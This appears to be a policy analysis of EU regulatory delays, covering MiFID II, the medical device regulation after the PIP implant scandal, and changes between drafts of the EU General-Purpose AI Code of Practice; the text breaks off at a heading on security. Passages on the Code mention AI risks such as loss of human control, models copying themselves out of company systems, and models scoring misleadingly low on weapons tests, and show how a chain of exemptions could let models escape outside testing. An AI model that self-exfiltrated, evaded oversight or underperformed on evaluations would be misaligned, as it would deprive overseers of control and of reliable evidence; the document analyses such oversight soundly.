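By January 2018 the law was more *precise* than it could have been a year earlier, because firms could look up whether a bond counted as liquid. It was also more *enforceable*, because authorities could use transaction and position reports for *independent checking*. In January 2017 they would have had legal duties but no data. The law remained equally *binding*. Its *scope* shrank slightly because legislators added exemptions when they postponed it. The *timing of disclosure* was worse for most bonds than in ESMA's draft, although EU law had previously required no such disclosure for bonds at all.

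The delay had a clear purpose. ESMA could name the systems it needed and the steps for building them, and anyone could check in January 2018 whether firms' reports were getting through. ESMA had asked for more time and also had to do the work. Markets Media's *Industry warned to keep working on MiFID II* quotes a remark that the request came from the regulator this time, not from financial firms. ESMA had less to gain from a weaker law than the firms the law covered, and a second failure would have embarrassed it.

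The fixed date mattered too. The reporting systems had a deadline and were ready. The stricter bond thresholds had an order but no dates, and each one needed a new decision, so the first threshold lasted for years. ESMA had proposed automatic steps, but the Commission adopted a text that kept the weak threshold in place by default. Under ESMA's proposal, anyone who wanted to keep that threshold would have had to show that the next step would cause harm.

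A postponement of AI rules can easily set a fixed date, as MiFID II's did, but the work to be done by then is less clearly defined. ESMA's programmers could test whether a database accepted reports from 300 venues, while a committee writing a standard on human oversight of AI must first agree on how much oversight is enough.

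## Repeated postponement: medical devices

MiFID II took effect on its second start date, but EU legislators have postponed parts of the medical device rules four times since 2020. Companies can sell some implants approved under the old rules until the end of 2027, more than ten years after the stricter law entered into force.

### Why the EU tightened the rules

In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a large maker of breast implants, was filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received them. The company held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (a private organisation that governments authorise to certify products). TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's paperwork and procedures rather than the implants. It also announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone.

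PIP deceived its certifier, but weak certification was a wider problem. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as a recalled model and found a certifier willing to approve it. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifier, so a strict one risks losing customers.

The Commission proposed a new law that year, and some members of Parliament wanted it to go further. Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms* reports that the consumer protection committee backed 148 amendments with no votes against, including tougher rules for high-risk devices and closer scrutiny of notified bodies.

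Parliament and the Council adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, together with a similar regulation on diagnostic tests. Makers of implants and other high-risk devices now generally have to test them on patients, and can no longer easily use a competitor's data by claiming that the two products are alike. Every notified body had to reapply for authorisation, and experts from the Commission and other countries joined the national authority in examining the applications. Notified bodies must also visit factories unannounced at least once every five years. A central database, Eudamed, was to let the public look up devices and their certificates.

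The law gave existing products no permanent exemption, so even a pacemaker that had been on sale for fifteen years needed a new certificate. This made the law more protective than one covering only new products, but it also meant that a few newly authorised certifiers had to reassess most of the market. The first of them qualified in January 2019, sixteen months before the requirements were due to take effect.

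### Four postponements

| Adopted | What moved | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Start of the device rules, from May 2020 to May 2021 | COVID-19 |
| January 2022 | Deadlines for older diagnostic tests, to between May 2025 and May 2027 | COVID-19 and too few certifiers |
| March 2023 | Expiry of old device certificates, from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028 | Risk of shortages |
| June 2024 | Deadlines for older diagnostic tests, to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029 | Risk of shortages |

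Only the 2020 postponement delayed the date when the new law began to apply. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)10* (2023) explains that legislators still kept May 2024 as the end of the transition for older devices. The other three postponements extended approvals that companies already held. Since May 2021, a newly designed device has therefore needed a certificate under the new law, while an older competing device could stay on sale with its old certificate.

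The 2023 extension was the largest. Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2023), told manufacturers that the reason was "an imminent risk of shortage of medical devices" and a possible public health crisis. According to a draft EU text published by the trade association Pharma Deutschland, the extra time would also let notified bodies "build up sufficient capacity".

Legislators attached conditions to the postponement. A company had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, sign a contract with it by 26 September 2024, and have a quality management system that met the new law. According to JD Supra, the Commission's plan also required that the device not present an unacceptable risk and that its design and purpose not have changed significantly. Older devices also had to follow the new law's rules on reporting accidents and monitoring products after sale.

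Suppose a company obtained a five-year certificate for a hip implant in April 2019. The certificate would have expired in April 2024, but if the company met the conditions, it could keep selling the implant until 31 December 2027 without producing the new clinical evidence. For most lower-risk devices, the limit is 31 December 2028.

Apart from extending the transition period, the bill changed almost nothing. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to extend transition period for medical devices*, the Commission published it on 6 January 2023 and stressed that the safety and performance requirements would stay the same. Parltrack records that Parliament adopted the Commission's text by 537 votes to 3, and the law was in force by 20 March. According to Global Compliance News, legislators also repealed a "sell-off" deadline, after which shops and hospitals would have had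 to stop supplying older stock. This mostly avoided throwing away usable products.

Diagnostic tests needed more time because the new law changed more for them. Notified bodies had examined about 8% of tests under the old rules, and the new rules raised that to about 80%. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that many tests, especially high-risk ones such as certain blood tests, still did not comply in early 2024. According to European Sources Online, the law that extended the tests' deadlines that June also introduced a requirement for manufacturers to give notice before they interrupt the supply of certain critical devices.

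### Whether the extra time created capacity

The numbers of notified bodies in the table are year-end counts from *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. The numbers of applications and certificates are running totals from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded.

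| Date of totals | Notified bodies for devices, nearest year-end | Device applications | Device certificates | Notified bodies for diagnostics, nearest year-end | Diagnostic certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 | 4 | 7 |
| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 | 6 | 125 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 7 | 268 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 12 | 798 |
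| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 13 | 1,490 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 19 | 2,318 |

The totals are rough. They include 9,724 applications to change existing device certificates, and some notified bodies altered how they counted along the way.

The number of notified bodies for devices nearly tripled, but the 2023 extension doesn't seem to have caused this. Eighteen qualified in the two years before the end of 2022, and only sixteen in the three years after. Authorising a notified body is slow, so many of those that qualified in 2023 had probably applied before anyone proposed the extension.

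The extension did give notified bodies time to certify devices. They issued about 90 device certificates a month between February 2021 and October 2022, and more than 430 a month in the year to February 2025. Even so, they could not have met the original deadline. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and by June 2024 notified bodies had issued only 8,900 new ones. One new certificate can replace several old ones, and companies had dropped some products, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain. Without an extension, hospitals would have lost many devices they used every day.

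The rest of the system was late too. The national authorities' joint group published its guidance on clinical evidence for older devices in April 2020, a month before the original start date. None of Eudamed's six modules was compulsory until May 2026, when companies had to start using four of them. The 2024 law made even this partial start possible by letting modules become compulsory one at a time, instead of only when all six were finished.

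### Whether companies used it

Companies were partly responsible for the queue. By March 2023, fourteen months before the old certificates were due to expire, they had filed only 10,818 applications. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to issue a new quality-system certificate, so a company that applied after March 2023 would probably have missed the deadline. Some had good reason to apply late, because notified bodies were scarce and some did not exist yet. The figures don't show how many companies tried and failed to find one.

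After the extension, applications peaked around the new filing deadline. The Austrian institute's two-monthly counts show 2,763 applications in the four months to the end of February 2024, 5,793 in the next four months, which included the deadline, and 2,015 in the four after that. The GDPR's websites and the US drug approvals followed the same pattern. The peak also suggests that the interim deadline mattered more than the distant one. If legislators had moved the expiry date to 2027 without setting an interim deadline, many companies might have waited until 2026 to apply.

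However, filing an application is easier than preparing a good one. In October 2022, 10 of 32 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In February 2026, 14 of 52 said so, a slightly smaller share. After three more years, companies either had not learned to submit complete files or still lacked enough reason to.

By 2025 many notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had too little to do. Team-NB's members cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, the first fall in staff in more than ten years. In *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026), the association said that submissions were still falling and that it expected this to continue until the vote on revising the law. Some notified bodies might have to close. Their own lack of resources now accounts for only 30 of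 the 524 reasons they gave for refusing device applications.

Team-NB evidently thinks that companies are waiting for easier rules, but it has an interest in saying so because its members earn more when companies apply. Part of the fall in applications has a simpler cause. Many companies had applied earlier than they otherwise would have to meet the 2024 deadline, and those with signed contracts can take their time until 2027 or 2028. The two explanations are compatible, since a manufacturer that already has permission to keep selling has little reason to pay for a full review this year if legislators may require less next year.

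### Lost devices and old devices

The extensions were mainly meant to prevent the loss of useful products. Eglovitch cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. This is a serious warning, but the figure doesn't measure harm to patients. It would include both a company that dropped one of nine similar catheters and a company that dropped the only one small enough for a newborn. Companies made these cuts despite the extensions, and would presumably have made more without them.

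The opposite harm, to patients who receive older devices whose makers have not supplied the new evidence, is even less certain in size. Most older devices are probably safe, since doctors have used them for years and companies must report accidents. But the PIP implants had also been on sale for years before anyone discovered that they contained industrial silicone. Eudamed's module for accident reports was not among the four that became compulsory in 2026, so outsiders cannot easily compare older devices with those that have passed the new review. The delay in building the database therefore makes it harder to measure the harm caused by the delay in certification.

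By the earlier break-even calculation, a rule with a ten-year life that starts 3.6 years late must give about 56% more protection a year to make up for the delay. Nobody claimed that the device rules would improve that much. The case for the 2023 extension depended on the exception to that calculation, where starting on time would do more harm than good. This was very likely true for devices with no substitute and less clearly true for devices with several certified competitors, but the extension covered both.

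### The proposal to revise the law

The Commission had to evaluate both laws by May 2027 and began early, in 2024. According to the law firm Crowell, the evaluation found that the laws had strengthened safety and performance, but often at disproportionate cost, in an industry where about 90% of companies are small or medium-sized. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising both laws. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains that the extensions had not been enough to solve the remaining problems.

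In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino lists the best-known changes, some of which are only procedural. For instance, making notified bodies' timelines predictable would help companies plan without reducing what they have to show.

Moving some devices to a lower class lowers a safety requirement. A device's class determines how closely a notified body examines it, and for most products in the lowest class the manufacturer declares compliance itself. Moving a device down can be reasonable if experience shows that its class was too high, but it still reduces independent checking.

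The Commission also wants to abolish fixed five-year recertification. This would save a lot of repeated paperwork, and whether it makes devices less safe depends on how thoroughly notified bodies check them after certification. The effect of a planned faster route for breakthrough devices similarly depends on how much evidence companies could supply after sale instead of before. The proposal would also take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category, Medical Device Network reports. That would remove a set of duties for AI in devices, unless the device rules imposed equivalent ones.

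Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) expected legislators to adopt the revision by summer 2026, but the revision is also late. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a vote of the full Parliament for December. Health ministers agreed the Council's position on 8 December, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text.

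TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association, objected the same day. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed parts of the Council's position but warned that fewer independent checks and lower requirements for AI would create safety gaps. It would prefer lighter checks for manufacturers with a proven safety record to lower requirements for everyone. The association's members sell these checks, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP. The objection still deserves an answer, because the EU wrote the 2017 law largely to make such checks stricter.

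### What happened to the requirements

Legislators kept the main safety requirements unchanged for more than eight years after adopting them. *Scope* and *bindingness* stayed the same for new devices, while older ones got a long exemption. *Precision* improved as the authorities issued guidance. *Independent checking* grew stronger for each device that passed the new review, but the unfinished database hurt *enforceability* and the *timing of disclosure*. The proposed revision would substantially weaken the requirements for the first time, mainly those on independent checking.

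The history of the device law counts against the view that a postponement by itself weakens a rule. Legislators reopened the law several times for technical reasons and mostly changed only the dates. The proposal to lower some requirements came when the Commission was also simplifying its laws on sustainability, data and AI, which suggests a common political cause.

Because of the delays, the Commission evaluated the law before many older devices had been reviewed under it, so legislators are revising requirements that have never applied to the whole market. They know what the new reviews cost the first companies to go through them, but much less about how many unsafe older devices the reviews would have identified.

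### Certifiers and AI evaluators

The Code includes a role for external evaluators of frontier models, but qualified ones are scarce, as notified bodies were in 2020. In both cases, a legislature can require outside checks immediately, but the people who carry them out need years of preparation. Team-NB says that training one assessor takes 12 to 18 months. An organisation will hire and train assessors only if it expects customers, and the 2025 layoffs show how quickly it can lose trained staff when customers wait. A firm date for compulsory outside testing would probably do more to create AI evaluators than postponing the requirement until enough of them exist.

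However, notified bodies had to replace more than 20,000 certificates for thousands of manufacturers, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A few good evaluation teams could cover them all, so a shortage of evaluators is a weaker excuse for delay in AI than it was in medical devices.

Assessing AI models is harder than assessing medical devices. Device assessors can rely on established methods for testing whether a hip implant wears out, but more trained staff would not settle how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. An eighteen-month review is tolerable for a device sold for ten years, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months. Anyone can also buy a breast implant and cut it open, while AI evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model.

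## What changed between the drafts of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The duties for frontier models began on time in August 2025, but the Code that explains how to meet them came late. Three published drafts preceded the final version, so anyone can check which commitments were added, cut or put back.

The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nine of them wrote the safety chapter. The first two drafts appeared on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), the third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. Participants from industry, universities and civil society sent 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

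The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is an awkward baseline because it was partly a sketch. The chairs called it "light in detail" and attached open questions to many of its measures, such as what counts as scientific rigour and who is fit to test a model. Dropping a promise from such a document matters less than dropping a duty from a law. The other possible baseline is Article 55, but every version of the Code went further than its four brief duties.

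The number of commitments for frontier models fell between drafts, but largely because the drafters merged them, so the count alone is misleading. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had nineteen, and the third draft had sixteen. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has ten, yet it is longer than the whole first draft, which also covered copyright and transparency.

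The table compares the first, third and final texts. It leaves out the second draft, which mainly clarified the first and added detail, but the explanations below cover the parts that the third draft reversed. The last column compares the final text with the first draft on the six tests. A "Framework" is a company's written policy for managing systemic risk, and a "Model Report" is its account of one model's risks, tests and safeguards.

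| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | First draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Six | Four | Four | Mixed: narrower scope, better precision |
| Quality of tests | "High scientific rigour", undefined | Standards of peer-reviewed science | Defined terms; sample results go to the AI Office | Stronger: precision, enforceability |
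| Performance indicators | Planned | None | None | Weaker than planned: precision |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, no listed exemptions | Compulsory from November 2025, with exemptions | Compulsory, with exemptions | Mixed: better precision, narrower scope |
| Decision to release | A cost-benefit analysis can justify it | Risk assessment informs it | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Stronger: bindingness |
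| Model Report reaches the AI Office | Before the decision | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Weaker: timing of disclosure |
| Review of the Framework | Yearly, on adequacy and adherence | Yearly, on adequacy; early assessment of each new model | Yearly or sooner, on adequacy and adherence | Slightly stronger: precision |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Same documents or summaries of reports, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker: bindingness, timing of disclosure |
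| Whistleblowers | Channels and protection | Promise not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as an example of good practice | Mixed: weaker bindingness, better precision |
| Serious incidents | No fixed deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Stronger: precision, timing of disclosure, enforceability |
| Security | Standard left open | A named security level | Protection against a described attacker | Stronger: precision |

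On most subjects, the final text is more specific than the first draft about what a company should do. It is weaker mainly on who sees the company's evidence and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft". That was fair for the list of risks and the protection of whistleblowers, but the third draft also contained the first deadlines for reporting incidents and a detailed standard for testing.

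### The risks every company must assess

The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The third draft and the final text list four, leaving out automated research and discrimination as separate items.

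The final text covers automated AI research more narrowly than the first draft did. The first draft treated faster AI development as a risk in its own right, because it could lead to unpredictable models. The final text instead lists a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one possible cause of loss of control, which it defines as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company whose models make its own researchers much faster therefore has to assess that mainly as a possible cause of loss of control.

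Protections against discrimination were weakened more. In a note to the third draft, the chairs wrote that some of the risks they had considered were serious but better handled by other laws, such as the GDPR, and by the AI Act's chapters on AI systems. A company that has signed the Code must still consider discrimination when listing possible risks, but it has to keep only those specific to the most capable models. Less capable models can also rank women's job applications too low, so most companies could probably drop discrimination from their lists.

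The chairs' reasoning was sensible in March 2025, but they left the risk to rules that legislators later postponed, including the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring tools. The GDPR and discrimination law apply in the meantime, but neither requires the testing and documentation that the Act will require for these tools.

The manipulation category also became narrower. The first draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The final text covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. An evaluator can design a test for that, but designing one for the homogenisation of knowledge would be very hard.

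The final text is stricter about risks outside the list. The first draft said that signatories "may" identify more. The final version requires them to follow a set process, starting from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and to describe that process in the Model Report. A company can still conclude that no risk outside the list qualifies, but the AI Office can read how it reached that conclusion.

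### How good the tests must be

The first draft called for evaluations of "high scientific rigour" and included a question for readers about how to define that term. The third draft required the results that a company sent to the AI Office to meet the standard of a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. Each testing team needed several qualified members, for example people with a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. The chairs suggested that 20 business days of testing would be enough for most risks.

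Samwald and colleagues define rigorous tests in the final text as those that are free of methodological errors, are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory, and can be reproduced by other researchers. The Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for many more samples. An official reading them could notice, for instance, that a model got a misleadingly low score on a weapons test because it refused to answer most of the questions.

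The glossary's new definition of "state of the art", the standard that Article 55 sets for evaluations, may matter as much. Under the third draft, a method could count as state of the art if there was a relevant industry consensus or if the AI Office confirmed it in guidance, so a handful of companies could have set their own standard by agreeing with each other. The final text defines "best practice" as what providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. Signatories commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art. In many other places they commit only to "appropriate" measures, for which best practice can be enough.

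The requirements for estimating risk became less demanding. Under the third draft, companies were to use their best efforts to express the listed risks as numbers. The final text also allows ratings in words, so a company may rate the risk of a biological attack as "moderate" if it uses at least state-of-the-art methods to reach that rating. Nobody knows how to calculate a reliable probability for such an event, and a made-up percentage would be worse than an honest rating in words. But two companies can easily mean different things by "moderate".

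### The missing performance indicators

The chairs originally planned three levels of detail: broad measures, more specific sub-measures and performance indicators that would show whether a company had complied. The safety part of the first draft contained no indicators. The second draft included example indicators, some of them numerical. The third draft contained none, and participants were told in its introduction not to expect any in the final Code.

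The notes to the third draft repeatedly explain that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could score well on them without achieving their purpose. One indicator counted the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's full abilities, but a careless team can spend 500 hours on that and learn less than a good team learns in 50. The chairs also thought that counting hours was unsuitable for companies of different sizes.

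Those are good reasons to drop that indicator, but weaker reasons to have no indicator at all, because a crude minimum can catch a company that has done almost nothing. The final text contains some such minimums, including the five samples per evaluation, but no measure of how much testing a company did. An official who suspects a company of testing too little has to argue about whether the work was rigorous, which takes longer than checking a number.

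### Testing by outsiders before release

The rule on outside testing changed more often than any other. In the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing" by testers such as the AI Office and outside evaluators before releasing a model. This went beyond the AI Act, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out.

The promise of outside testing had no exemptions, but it was very loose. It applied "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers", and the chairs left open when such testing might be unnecessary. A company could have hired one expert for a week and claimed that this was enough.

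The second draft added an exemption for models similar to ones that had already proved safe. It still named the AI Office as a possible tester, which worried some participants. The chairs clarified in the third draft that companies could choose their own evaluators.

The third draft was the first to set out the rule for external assessment in detail. Before releasing a model, a signatory had to get outside evaluators to assess every systemic risk it had identified. Evaluators needed either recognition from the AI Office or both proven expertise and good information security. The signatory had to give them enough time and access, including, where necessary, to a version of the model without its safeguards. Because participants had complained that there were too few evaluators, the rule would have taken effect on 2 November 2025, three months after the legal duties.

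Nine days after that draft appeared, the German think tank interface (2025) described compulsory outside assessment as still "fiercely contested". The final text kept the requirement. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, an appendix requires independent external evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A company that uses either exemption must justify it in its Model Report.

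#### The "similarly safe" exemption

A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if it shows that its new model is no more dangerous in that respect than an older "safe reference model". The older model must have completed the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must also know the older model well, which is easy if it built it. It may use a competitor's model only if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the model's parameters.

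The company then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, which can be quick to run. A similar test in the third draft required the scores to be "all lower or equal". The final text allows a negligible margin of error and lets companies disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

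A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the exemption, since companies release flagships because the new models can do more. The exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, where repeating every outside test would achieve little.

Small differences between models could still add up over time. In an example with invented scores, a company's reference model scores 60 on a test of biological knowledge. Its next model scores 61, and the company treats the gain as minor. Once that model has completed the company's own risk process and the AI Office has its Model Report, it can serve as the reference for a third model, which scores 62. After ten such steps the score is 70, and no outsider has tested any of the models for biological risk, because the definition of a reference model does not require outside testing. The AI Office would see a justification each time and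 could object, but to catch the total gain it would have to compare the latest model with the first one rather than with the one just before it.

The Code's late publication slightly widened this exemption. The third draft let older models serve as references without going through the Code's process if they were on the market before 2 May 2025, the day the Code was due. The final text uses the day of publication instead, so models released during the ten-week delay also qualify, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

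#### When no evaluator can be found

The third draft required companies to make their "best efforts" to find an evaluator, for instance by starting early and advertising publicly for at least two weeks. If they found none, they could still release the model, but had to count the missing assessment as an additional source of uncertainty when judging the risk.

This exemption was hard to avoid while there were so few evaluators, because without it the shortage would have blocked new models. But the company partly controls whether its search for an evaluator succeeds. The chairs confirmed that it could turn down evaluators who would not agree to protect its trade secrets, even if nobody else was available. It also decides when to start looking, and an evaluator who hears about a model two weeks before release may have to decline.

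Evaluators must not depend financially on the company they assess. The glossary does not make clear whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence. Presumably a laboratory would fail if it earned most of its income from one developer, but pass if it had many clients. Evaluators face the same pressure to be lenient as certifiers of medical devices, and because there are only a few frontier developers, they have even fewer other customers to turn to if they lose one.

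The final rule is narrower than the first draft's but much harder to evade unnoticed. The first draft called for "sufficient" testing, which could have meant almost anything. Now a company that uses no outside evaluator has to tell the AI Office which exemption it relied on and why. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft on this point because companies could not excuse themselves as easily as under the second.

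#### Access after release

Outside researchers gained more clearly from the final text. In the first draft, companies would "enable meaningful independent testing" of released models, which "could" include giving researchers access. In the final text, companies commit to giving an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. This commitment also exempts similarly safe models.

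Companies also promise not to sue or otherwise punish evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service. Companies may delay publication of a finding by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing it would materially increase the risk. The limit in the third draft was 30 days, so the usual maximum grew from about four weeks to six.

### The decision to release

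Every version of the Code left the company to decide how much risk was acceptable, but the versions differ in what follows from that decision.

In the first draft, a company would write down the conditions under which it would not release a model, but it could release the model anyway if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. A company that expected large profits or scientific benefits could therefore have justified exceeding its own limit. Under the third draft, the company would compare the measured risk with its criteria to "inform" the decision. The final text has no cost-benefit exception, and signatories "will only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This condition also applies to developing and using a model, so it covers models that a company does not release.

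Each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The second draft would have required companies to define their levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs removed this requirement in the third draft because it clashed with the freedom they had given companies to define the levels differently. So one company may stop at a level of biological knowledge that another considers acceptable, and both can comply with the code.

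Companies still face some restrictions when they set their own risk levels. For the four listed risks, the levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The AI Office can then check a company's conduct against the limits that company wrote, even if it has no common scale for all companies.

### What the AI Office learns, and when

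The first draft committed companies to sending their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", especially before a release. Officials could have asked questions while the company was still deciding. The third draft moved the deadline to the release itself.

The final text keeps that deadline but allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. For a model released on Monday 2 March 2026, the full report could arrive as late as Monday 23 March. The interim report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. It does not have to contain the test results, so officials may wait up to three more weeks for most of the evidence.

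The three weeks matter most if the company publishes the model's parameters, because it can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

#### The assessment that disappeared

The third draft would also have given the AI Office early information about planned models. A company has to notify the Office when it knows that a planned model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training starts. Under the draft, it would then have had four weeks to send an "adequacy assessment" covering the model's expected abilities, any test results so far and the planned safeguards. If serious risks arose during development, the company would have had to update the assessment at set milestones, though not more often than every 12 weeks. The draft's examples of such risks included a model able to copy itself out of the company's systems and AI that made the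 company's researchers five times as productive.

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's "mechanism for pre-deployment information sharing", apparently meaning this one, and hoped it would be made more robust. The final text has no equivalent. The company must complete its Framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it, so the office should receive it at least about a week before release. But a Framework describes general procedures and need not include any test results for the new model.

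The removal of the early assessment is probably the largest loss between the third draft and the final text. A model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or if the company relies on it to build the next one. With the early assessment, the AI Office would have learned about such a model while it was still in training.

The Code no longer requires an early adequacy assessment of each model, but companies must still review whether their Framework is adequate for their models. They must do this at least once every 12 months after a release, and sooner if circumstances change. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, has described adequacy assessments as removed from the Code, which is true only of the early assessments.

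They must also review whether they have followed it and list any occasions when they did not. The third draft dropped this second check because companies complained about paperwork, but the final text restored it. Unlike the third draft, the final text does not commit companies to send the review to the AI Office.

The final text also restored regular updates. The first draft would have had companies repeat the relevant tests at least every six months after release. The third draft replaced the fixed interval with a list of triggers, such as a serious incident. Under the final text, companies must update a report when something undermines its conclusions, and must also send a new version at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-monthly version if the model's abilities have not changed or if they will release a better model within a month.

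### What the public learns

The first two drafts committed companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions for dangerous details and trade secrets. In the third draft, companies had to do so only where publication was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk. The final text keeps that condition ("if and insofar as necessary") and requires only summaries. Companies do not have to publish even a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

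The chairs said in March 2025 that they made the change to fit the AI Act more closely. The Act has no provision on publishing these documents, so a company could fairly have objected that the Code was adding a duty. The chairs also noted that publication was already "common practice in the industry". Companies may well keep publishing without a commitment, though one would be most useful if a company wanted to stop.

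Publishing only a summary makes outside criticism harder. If a company publishes its full results, a biologist can notice that the test questions about viruses were too easy. A "high-level description" may include only the conclusion that the model stayed below the company's limit. The AI Office still gets the full report, so its powers are unchanged, but it loses free help from outsiders who might spot errors.

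### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a company skipped a test. The first draft committed companies to set up whistleblowing channels and give "appropriate" protection to those who use them. The second restated parts of the EU's whistleblower directive. Participants worried that two versions of the same rules would cause confusion, so the third draft referred to the directive instead of restating it, and added a short promise that companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks.

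In the final text, that promise appears in a list of "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, alongside anonymous staff surveys and clear messages from senior managers. The wording on retaliation is more detailed than before and mentions dismissal, demotion, legal action and hostile working conditions. But companies commit only to promoting a healthy risk culture and taking appropriate measures. A company that punished a whistleblower could argue that it had met the commitment in other ways, although the AI Office would probably not be persuaded.

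After the third draft, the Code's commitment to protect whistleblowers became an example, so the European Policy Centre's statement that the protection was removed is not quite accurate. Article 87 of the AI Act also applies the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Code cannot change that. The difference is greatest at small developers. Participants in the drafting pointed out that the directive does not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the third draft's commitment would have filled a gap there.

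### Serious incidents

The first draft repeated Article 55's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and set no deadlines. Lawyers could have argued for months about what delay was undue. The third draft adapted the deadlines that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, and the final text largely kept them. A company must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
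- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The last round of drafting loosened one reporting deadline. In the third draft, the ten-day limit covered any "grave harm to a person's physical integrity". It now covers only deaths, so a company has five more days to report that its model contributed to someone losing their sight. However, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is now enough to trigger all four deadlines, whereas the third draft did not mention suspicion for infrastructure and cybersecurity incidents.

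The time companies must keep their records also grew, from 12 months in the second draft to 36 months in the third and at least five years in the final text.

The first draft committed companies to report near misses as well as actual incidents. The code now requires them to report patterns of near misses only if these seem connected to an actual incident. A near miss can still require a company to update the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, but with no fixed deadline.

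All the deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a company that barely monitors its models would rarely miss one. The final text partly addresses this by committing companies to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, and to tell users how to report them.

### Security against theft

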